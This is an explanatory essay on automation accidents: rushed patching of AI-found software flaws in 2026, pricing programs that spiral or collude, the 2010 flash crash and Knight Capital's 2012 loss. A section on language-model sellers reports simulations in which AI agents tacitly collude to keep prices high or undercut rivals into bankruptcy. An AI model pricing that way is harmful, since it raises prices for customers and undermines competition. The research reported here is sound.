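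AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws, but testing of the fixes has not kept pace. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on November 18 that a fix for a critical banking system used to get a week of testing. Now it has to go straight into production, the live system customers use, because attackers are already exploiting the flaw. *Satya Nadella says AI-found bugs will make outages more likely* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three critical patches for open-source software came out the day he spoke. Four days later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that companies sometimes had too little time to test how changes would interact, especially on older systems. He expected the risk of disruption to last for months, according to IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026). In the Reuters report that The Straits Times carried,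 Yuval Itzchakov, whose company A Security sells AI-driven security testing, said that emergency patches were going into core infrastructure within hours. These patches change components that many programs depend on, so a mistake in one patch can disrupt many programs at once.

In the queue formula, a team that could test 150 fixes a month and received 100 had a load of 67 percent. If it now receives 1,000, its load is far above 100 percent, and the backlog grows by 850 a month unless the team adds people, tests less or leaves some flaws open. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's AI model Mythos had exposed. That is a third more staff, while Microsoft's fixes increased at least eightfold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a bank doesn't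 use every Microsoft product and runs a lot of other software. John Cosgrove, head of a resilience consultancy, said in the Reuters report that banks had focused on efficiency and cost-cutting in their use of AI, and that the resulting technical deficit might not have been a problem without the new speed and scale of changes.

Making more fixes raises the chance of a breakage, even if each fix is as safe as before. Suppose each fix has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking something, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n fixes breaks something is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 6 percent for 60 fixes and 70 percent for 1,200. To keep the risk at 6 percent with 1,200 fixes, testers would have to make each fix about twenty times safer. If shorter testing instead raised the chance per fix to 0.3 percent, the chance of at least one breakage would be 97 percent, though most breakages would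 be minor.

Fixes can also interact, as Smith pointed out. Sixty fixes make 1,770 pairs, and 1,200 make 719,400. In most pairs the fixes don't interact, but a shorter test is less likely to find the pairs in which they do.

### Why companies install patches early

Testing a patch for another week is risky if attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Suppose a break-in would cost a bank ten times as much as a failed patch, and a week of testing lowers the chance that the patch fails from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Testing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.15 percent. At 0.1 percent, the bank should test. At 1 percent, the expected loss from waiting is almost seven times the expected saving, so the bank should install the patch at once, even though more patches will fail this way.

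AI has probably made it riskier to delay installing patches. Taking a week to test them used to be an acceptable risk partly because attackers needed time too. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Childs thinks AI is better at this than at finding and exploiting new flaws in closed-source software, whose makers keep the code private. Before Microsoft's November release came out, attackers were exploiting only one of the flaws it fixed. For many of the others, the release may have prompted attackers to start developing exploits.

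Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, compared the choice to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He told Forlini that the closure is disruptive but a collapse would be worse. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, says the pace of recent developments makes it essential to adopt AI quickly to review code and fix vulnerabilities. Smith warned of disruption but also urged people to keep installing updates.

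This argument applies only to flaws that attackers are likely to use, and attackers use few flaws. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, quoted in the Reuters report, said that about 100,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2026 and that 1,363 of them, or 1.4 percent, were known to have led to real attacks. He concluded that defenders with limited resources should first work out which flaws need attention. If a company rushed fixes for only the 63 flaws in the November release that Microsoft rated critical, and tested the rest at the usual pace, the assumed 0.1 percent chance of breakage per fix would give a 6 percent chance that at least one rushed fix broke something. That is about the same as the chance for a whole month's fixes a year earlier.

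Companies can't always choose which fixes to install. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one cumulative update, which a customer can delay but usually can't split. Nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will choose, and severity ratings are an imperfect guide. Microsoft rated the one flaw already under attack in November as only moderate. The 1.4 percent also leaves out undetected attacks and might have been higher if companies had patched more slowly. A company that has to hurry can still limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few machines first.

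### Whether patches caused the outages

A series of prominent failures began two days after the November release. Microsoft's email and office services failed on Thursday, November 12, and a fault in the air traffic control system grounded US flights on Friday. On Monday customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble reaching their accounts. On Tuesday an outage hit a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), and several Apple services went down after an internal update.

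At least two of these had other explanations. Microsoft says AI did not cause its outage, and the government says the flight stoppage followed the replacement of old copper wires with fiber (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Trust, but prepare*).

The evidence about the NSA and the banks is stronger but mostly secondhand. According to Stanciuc's summary of a report in *The Washington Sun*, three people familiar with private talks said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. Warner's staff could have heard the same private accounts, so these may not be independent confirmations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the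 record that the banking problems were glitches associated with security updates, but IANS reports no technical details from him.

The organizations' own statements are less specific. JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system," according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). The NSA said the trouble occurred during "scheduled routine maintenance." Neither statement mentions AI or patches, but neither rules them out, since installing patches is a kind of maintenance and a patch can introduce a bug. Rushed patches are a plausible cause of both outages and probably the best available explanation, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

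The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, overstates AI's role. In the accounts he relies on, AI found the flaws, and the failures came from the updates that organizations then installed. He also quotes Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of Homeland Security, who blamed new technology on top of "really old computer systems."

Officials said repeatedly that the outages were unrelated. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that there was so far no indication of a link. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the events were distinct and had different causes, according to Tucker and Toropin (2026) in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. But he also said that patching was at times "creating short-term disruption." Both statements can be true. If the NSA and a bank each broke something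 by rushing their own patches, the same pressure to patch quickly contributed to both failures, even though no fault passed from one to the other and no attacker was behind both. Some of the patches may even have been the same, because large organizations share components such as Java, a widely used programming platform. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that AI found flaws in Java that month and that Oracle, which owns Java, urged customers to install a critical patch.

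Sources also disagree about how far the trouble at JPMorgan spread. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages that week. Bussewitz and Sweet report that on the Monday, Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services were working, and that the trouble centered on Chase customers and people at other banks trying to transact with Chase. The operator of Zelle, a payment network shared by the large banks, said the network was fully operational. By this account, the failure delayed payments between Chase and other banks but did not stop the other banks' own services. Perrow similarly found that the computer failures of 2000 stayed isolated.

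Nadella also compared the disruption with 2000 when an interviewer asked whether it was a passing phase, but he said he had no view yet. The repairs for 2000 dealt with one known flaw and had a fixed deadline. Steinhauer expects discoveries to peak and then decline as companies repair the underlying problems in their software. The decline could take longer if better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. How long the disruption lasts also depends on how quickly testing catches up. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities at machine speed while testing and deployment safeguards remain at human speed. Faster automated tests and rollback would narrow that gap without requiring companies to leave known flaws open for another week.

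## Pricing programs that drive each other's prices up or down

It is usually hard to know how fast an error will grow, but when two programs each set their price as a fixed multiple of the other's, the product of the two multiples gives the rate. In 2011, two such programs on Amazon, each following a reasonable rule, raised the price of a biology book to more than $23 million.

### *The Making of a Fly*

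A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, from $1,730,045.91. When Eisen reloaded the page the next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

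He kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27 percent. This number is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. Bordeebook's price on the first day was about $2.2 million. Ten daily rounds multiply a price by about 10.8, which gives $23.7 million, and the price did peak at $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

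Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. If the other copy had cost a steady $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule seems odder, since any buyer could see the cheaper copy. Eisen thinks bordeebook didn't own the book. It had far more positive feedback than most sellers, so a few buyers might pay extra for reliability. If one did, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere and send it on, so it needed the markup to cover that purchase.

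On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook soon cut its price to $134.97, which is again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so its program was still applying the same rule. If profnath's program also resumed its old rule, the climb would have started again, and bordeebook's price would have taken about 51 daily rounds to return to its peak. The first climb may have lasted about that long, if it began at a similar price.

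Neither program malfunctioned. Eisen blamed the lack of a "sanity check" on the prices they produced. In Perrow's terms, the interaction was complex, because neither seller had planned it or, apparently, noticed it. But the coupling was loose, since a day passed between rounds and nobody had to buy the book.

### When prices spiral and when they settle

Suppose seller A charges *a* times B's price and B charges *b* times A's. Each round multiplies both prices by *ab*, so prices rise without limit if *ab* is above 1 and fall toward zero if it is below 1. If each seller undercuts the other by 1 percent, *ab* is about 0.98 and prices halve every 35 rounds.

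If the gain is exactly 1, prices stay wherever the last disturbance left them. MediaPost reports that former Amazon employees described such a case to the *Wall Street Journal*. Amazon would match a competitor's discount, and other retailers would follow. After Target started one such round and then ended its sale, Amazon and the others stayed at the low price because they were still matching one another.

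Prices set only from a rival's price have no sensible level to return to. Including something else in the rule, such as the seller's own cost, gives them one. Suppose seller A charges $10 plus half of seller B's price, and B matches A. Both prices settle at $20. If a mistake raises B's price to $28, A goes to $24 and B follows, then both go to $22, then $21. The loop gain is 0.5, so each round halves the error. In general, a disturbance dies away if the loop gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

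With three or more sellers in a ring, each following the next, the gain is the product of all their multipliers. If two sellers undercut by 1 percent and a third adds 5 percent, the gain is 1.029, so prices rise even though most of the sellers are undercutting. When every seller follows all the others, the multipliers form a matrix, and prices keep rising if its largest eigenvalue (the growth factor of its fastest-growing pattern) exceeds 1 in absolute value.

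More sellers can also stop a spiral. If both programs in Eisen's case tracked the cheapest new copy, a third new copy at a fixed $50 would have kept profnath's price just under $50 and bordeebook's at about $63. The spiral was possible only because there were just two new copies, each priced according to the other.

The gain determines how much an error grows per round, and the update speed determines how many rounds pass before people can respond. At a gain of 1.268, prices double roughly every three rounds, which takes three days with daily updates. If a round took 15 minutes, the 51 rounds from $134.97 to the peak would take less than 13 hours, and most of them could happen while a seller was asleep.

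A round of price changes takes as long as its slowest seller, so one slow seller delays every loop that includes it. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* found large differences in how often online retailers update their prices. The retailer that updated daily charged 10 percent more for the same products than the fastest one, and those that updated weekly charged about 30 percent more. Two fast retailers can still form a loop that doesn't include the slow ones.

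Price limits are the usual safeguard. Most repricing tools apply simple percentage rules, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, and almost all let the seller set a minimum and a maximum price to avoid a repeat of *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's limit can stop the whole loop. If profnath had set a maximum of $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $254. But a limit only stops prices from moving further, as circuit breakers do on stock exchanges. Prices then stay where they stopped until somebody corrects them, so a maximum of $1 million would have been little help to buyers.

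### The penny prices of December 2014

A price floor also has to work when the pricing program fails. RepricerExpress automatically adjusted sellers' prices on Amazon's UK site to keep them competitive. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on December 12, 2014, it cut the prices of thousands of products to as little as one penny. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) reported that the error affected around 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items, though the estimate came from Feedvisor, a competitor.

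Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out that the tool set prices below the sellers' chosen minimums, which it was never supposed to do. The same software set the prices and enforced the minimums, so one fault broke both. Amazon had separate pricing alerts, and in a statement published by ChannelX (2014), RepricerExpress's chief executive urged sellers not to switch them off.

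It is doubtful that this was a spiral. Fortune (2014) described a "self-reinforcing loop" that repriced goods down to a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the cause was still unclear, and the chief executive said only that the software had sent incorrect prices to Amazon. A simpler fault is more likely, because a program that sends the wrong price can cause the whole drop in one step. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1 percent per round, they need about 340 rounds to get from £10 to a penny, or roughly one every ten seconds if the price fell within the hour.

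New prices were correct within about an hour of the first report, and restoring the old ones took a few hours more. By then customers had placed orders. Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, learned of the problem when a competitor phoned him, and had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. He took his shop offline at once, but Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 worth of his orders as dispatched, and those could not be cancelled, according to The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas*. He thought the total might exceed £100,000.

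Amazon said, without giving figures, that it had cancelled "the vast majority" of the orders immediately and that only a small number had gone through. Sellers who packed their own goods could cancel orders themselves, but those who stored stock in Amazon's warehouses depended on Amazon to stop a process that normally ran without them. One of them phoned to stop an order for 59 mobile phones at a penny each, but the warehouse marked it as dispatched 24 hours later. Penny orders were still going out almost 72 hours after the fault, according to *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*, Manchester Digital's reprint of a Guardian report.

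Go2Games, a video game retailer, shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods for £146.59. Its chief executive said the loss could have exceeded £300,000 if more of its stock had been in Amazon's warehouses. The stock it kept elsewhere acted as a buffer because orders for it didn't ship automatically.

### How collusion differs from an error spiral

Pricing programs can also keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms, which is called algorithmic collusion. Unlike Bordeebook's $23 million price, these high prices are stable and profitable for the firms.

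Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed how pricing programs can drive each other's prices up. They simulated a market in which two sellers each used a Q-learning program, which estimates by trial and error how much profit each price will bring in each situation. The programs could choose among 15 prices and stored only the previous period's prices. Nobody instructed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. On a scale where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit, their profits ended up between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

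To find out what kept prices high, the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time. After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower in the next period before recovering, so the disturbance grew briefly and then died away, whereas in an error spiral it would have kept growing. Collusion therefore behaves like a feedback loop with a gain below 1 that settles at a high price. It is a problem for customers and competition authorities, but a poor example of an accident.

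The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. With four sellers instead of two, the average gain fell from 85 to 56 percent.

### Sellers that use language models

Language models need less practice to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices. Two agents instructed to maximize long-run profit settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level. That markup fell to 10 percent when one agent pursued only short-run profit, and to 7 percent when one had less of its rival's price history. Such differences between sellers tended to weaken collusion, though pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the result. With three sellers the markup was 36 percent, but with five it was only 3 percent.

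The way a pricing model is set up can affect prices as much as the choice of model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models set prices for two sellers of identical goods, and all the customers went to the cheaper seller. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Models that saw only summaries and chose a range of prices for 25 or 50 periods at a time quickly drove prices close to the competitive level.

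In one of their runs, a feedback loop formed between a language model and a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period on, the model charged exactly what the program charged. Sellers with equal prices split the customers, so the program made a sale each period and raised its price, and the model matched each increase. They reached the highest permitted price in period 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, chosen as an illustration. The climb was profitable throughout because the highest permitted price was also the one that maximized the sellers' joint profit. Above that price, customers would presumably have stopped buying, and the program would have lowered its price. The two booksellers' rules apparently had no such correction, since weeks without a sale did not lower their prices.

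Falling prices were more destructive in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), which simulated five firms selling one product for 365 days. The same language model ran all five firms. Each firm saw some of its rivals' prices from the day before, and each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87 percent went bankrupt, compared with 67 percent with GPT 5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are rough because each model had only three runs, or 15 firms. Where firms failed, the low prices did not last, because the survivors charged about three and a half times the product's cost.

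Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When all five firms run by Gemini had this instruction, the bankruptcy rate fell to 7 percent, but when only three had it, the rate stayed above 80 percent. Letting customers compare all five firms instead of three strengthened the incentive to undercut, and more than 65 percent of firms then failed with every model, even when all five had the instruction.

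A spiral can't explain all of these failures, since some firms failed even though every firm had orders not to sell below cost. The simulation takes 5 percent of each firm's cash every day, so a firm that makes no profit loses half its reserve in about two weeks, even before overheads. Firms with so little slack may fail after a modest mistake, such as buying too much stock. The experiment shows that language models can set prices that put their firms out of business in a market with thin reserves, even when given the firms' costs. It does not measure a loop gain, which would require changing one firm's price and tracking the effect on the others, as Calvano and colleagues did.

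### How common spirals are

Eisen thought the price spiral he had stumbled on could not be the only one. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing, according to a study that Calvano and colleagues cite. But spirals are far less common than automated pricing, and minimum and maximum prices stop many loops before they become serious enough to count as accidents.

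The best field evidence shows mild downward pressure on prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that firms that started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent. This is ordinary competition, and it is good for customers. Tool makers responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price in the hope that competitors will follow. These strategies would be pointless unless programs tended to push one another's prices down and keep them there.

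Amazon gave a similar reason for Project Nessie, a pricing program deployed in 2014. A spokesman told Fortune (2023) that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices "so low that they were unsustainable." The US Federal Trade Commission, which sued Amazon, alleges that the company used Nessie to raise prices across the market. According to the complaint, in 2018 alone Nessie set prices for items that shoppers viewed more than 400 million times. Amazon has an interest in its version, but the two accounts are compatible, because raising a price and waiting for rivals to follow can both end a downward price spiral and be a step toward collusion.

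The known cases are a poor guide to how common price spirals are, because absurd prices attract attention while a loop that stops at a seller's minimum looks like a sale. Spirals that reach millions of dollars are probably rare now, and small ones that end at a limit are probably common. There is even less evidence about sellers that use language models. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such deployments were too recent to have produced public data at scale. Bichler and colleagues note that in some commercial designs, an agent prepares price changes for a person to approve. If that person approves changes once a day, any loop through that seller slows to one round a day. The price of *The Making of a Fly* climbed at that pace for at least ten days before anyone stepped in.

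## Trading programs and sudden market crashes

The two booksellers' programs reset their prices once a day, and nobody had to buy at those prices. Programs on a financial exchange respond to one another within thousandths of a second, and each trade commits both sides to pay or deliver. Two American accidents, in 2010 and 2012, show what can happen at that speed. Both came before language models, but official investigators reconstructed them in unusual detail.

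### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices were already down over 4 percent from the day before. They fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate the share and futures markets, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of their report's summary.

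The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets all day, and standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

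Selling in proportion to volume is usually sensible, because heavy trading tends to mean there are many buyers. But many of the program's first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell constantly and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. With too few other buyers, they began trading with one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the volume without moving the contracts to buyers who would keep them, and the sell program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

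To see how strong this feedback might be, suppose that each contract the program sells leads to five more trades as fast traders resell it. Each sale then adds six contracts to the volume, so the program sells 9 percent of six, or 0.54, extra contracts in the next minute. Because this loop gain is below 1, the selling does not grow without limit, but it settles at about twice the pace it would have reached without the resales.

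The E-mini's price fell about 3 percent in four minutes and another 1.7 percent in the next 15 seconds. By then the standing orders to buy were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, and investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 of those contracts. Without it, and if everyone else had behaved the same, the second group would have bought more than the first group sold.

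Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, carried the fall into the share market. They bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, or units of a fund called SPY that tracks the same index. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a large price move. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether their own systems could cope. Many withdrew, and some traded by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

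Orders to sell at the market price then met only placeholder bids, some as low as a penny, which dealers post because a rule requires them to always quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. But over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

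### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard halts trading when such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent at that day's prices. During the halt, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. An auction then sets a single price, and normal trading resumes.

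Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and by 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the fall. The sell program kept running under the same rule until about 2:51, but prices rose because there were now enough buyers to absorb its sales.

A five-second halt reduces the risk of offering to buy, though it gives people little time to think. In a rapid fall, anyone who offers to buy may get the contract just before the price drops again, so waiting is safer, but if every buyer waits, the price drops further. During a halt nobody can trade against a new offer, so buyers can all return before trading resumes, and the reopening auction gives them the same price. For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short pauses with coordinated reopenings in a 2014 draft of their study.

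The share-trading firms' own pauses had the opposite effect. Each firm stopped trading when it reached its own limits, while sell orders kept arriving and were filled at whatever offers to buy remained. A pause works as a buffer if it stops buyers and sellers together, but it worsens the shortage of buyers if it stops only them. Regulators soon introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share across all US exchanges for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Similar halts caused problems in August 2015.

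The halt may not have been the only reason for the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades became increasingly late as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labeled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterward. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, and returned when they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and accept that the halt may have been necessary too. The SEC and CFTC did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash. The timing of the recovery fits the halt well, but the halt and the labeling happened too close together for us to separate their effects from a single crash.

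### What the fast traders contributed

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts on May 6 and the three days before to find out whether high-frequency traders behaved differently in the crash. They classed 16 of the most active accounts as high-frequency traders and measured, second by second, how these accounts' holdings moved with prices. This pattern did not change significantly during the fall, but it did for market makers, the study's term for slower traders whose business was also buying and reselling.

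The fast traders' usual behavior left little protection against a large sale. Their combined net holdings were enough to absorb ordinary mismatches between buyers and sellers, but never went above about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Even together with the market makers, they never held more than 6,000, which is 8 percent of the mutual fund's order.

High-frequency traders also tended to trade just before the price moved. On the three earlier days, they made 34 percent of the purchases that accepted a standing offer, but 58 percent of such purchases among the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose. Their selling before price drops followed almost the same pattern. In a calm market, this makes the price move slightly sooner than it otherwise would. On May 6, when few buyers were left, the same kind of trading used up the remaining offers. The 2014 draft said that high-frequency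 traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it." The published version says only that their trading pattern stayed the same, and makes no claim about causes. An unchanged pattern can help explain why a large sale did so much damage, though not why the crash happened on that day.

The emphasis on the mutual fund's order is also disputed. According to Fortune (2016), many critics attacked the SEC's conclusion, and the CME contested it. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a finding by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which set a lowest acceptable price. Price may therefore have affected the program's selling more than the official report suggests. However, Aldrich and colleagues analyzed every order in the E-mini market and found the official explanation consistent with the data.

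*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that the arbitrage link between futures and shares failed when it was most needed. Arbitrage normally lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in others. If it breaks down, the seller can sell only to buyers in that first market. The SEC and CFTC emphasized that arbitrage had spread the fall to shares. Both effects are possible, because a link that passes on selling pressure also relieves the market where the pressure started. Cutting the link would have protected shares for a while but left the E-mini with even fewer buyers.

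The speed of selling seems to have made the 2010 fall worse. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared the price falls in five crashes with those a standard model of trading would predict from the amount sold. Prices temporarily fell more than predicted in 2010 and less in 1929, when selling was slower and markets were less integrated. In Perrow's terms, the looser coupling of 1929 may have softened the fall, though it did not prevent a crash. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of speed from everything else that changed in 80 years.

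Fast trading in a stressed market does not always produce a crash. On August 9, 2011, the CME handled more messages than on any previous day. That afternoon the E-mini's price followed a path similar to that of May 6, 2010, but did not suddenly plunge.

US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and the CFTC found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because orders placed so far from the current price had almost no measurable effect on later prices. If they are right, the crash did not require malice. It did not require a malfunction either, since the sell program, the fast traders' programs and the firms' automatic pauses all seem to have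 worked as intended. The crash resembles a normal accident because the harm came from a combination nobody had foreseen, but Perrow's definition requires failures, and the clearest candidate is a poor choice of settings for the sale.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing program sent millions of orders that no customer had placed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

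The program, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for different exchanges. It contained a function, Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to detect when the exchanges had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on August 1. The code was to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, technicians installed the code on a few servers at a time. One technician missed the last of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

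Installing an update in stages helps only if the fault appears before every machine has the update. The orders that would reveal the mistake were meant for the new exchange program and did not arrive until August 1, after the installation was supposedly complete.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because no counter stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the exchanges had filled the customers' orders, but did not pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million.

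Starting at 8:01 a.m., almost 90 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that could have served as a warning. They named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled," but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew steadily, they passed that limit in about a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. A monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

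Knight's technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Undoing an update is a natural reaction when trouble follows it, and automatic rollback follows the same reasoning. But the older version of the program contained Power Peg, and orders carrying the flag were still arriving, so all eight servers were now faulty instead of one. Knight stayed connected to the exchanges throughout because it had no clear rule about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

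### A normal accident or a component failure

This was arguably a component failure accident, because one missed server set it off and a simple remedy was available. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented it. Comparing the number of orders leaving SMARS with the number entering it would also have revealed the fault almost immediately.

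But the missed server was dangerous only because of earlier decisions. The eighth server would not have started Power Peg if Knight had given the new code its own flag or had deleted Power Peg in 2003. If the counter had still been in place, Power Peg would have stopped once the exchanges had filled each order. The people who moved the counter in 2005 could hardly have known that someone would reuse the flag seven years later.

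Knight's accident was a normal accident by Perrow's test, because no one had foreseen how one failure would lead to the next. The failed repair is good evidence of this, since the technicians would not have removed the new code if they had understood what the old code was doing. That does not mean the accident was unavoidable. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it mistakenly used test data in live trading, and it fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. A firm-wide limit that stopped trading automatically would have contained both errors, whatever their causes.

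The market as a whole was more loosely coupled than Knight's own systems. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume, and some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have while others got better ones. The error did not cause a general crash through other firms' programs, and Knight bore most of the loss.

### How similar models could trade alike

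A language model that takes several seconds to answer can't compete with programs that trade in milliseconds. AI agents are more likely to take over decisions like the mutual fund's about when to sell, how much, and with which program. An agent might choose better than the fund did, for example by noticing that buyers were scarce and spreading the sale over the day. The danger is that many funds' agents might make the same decision at the same time.

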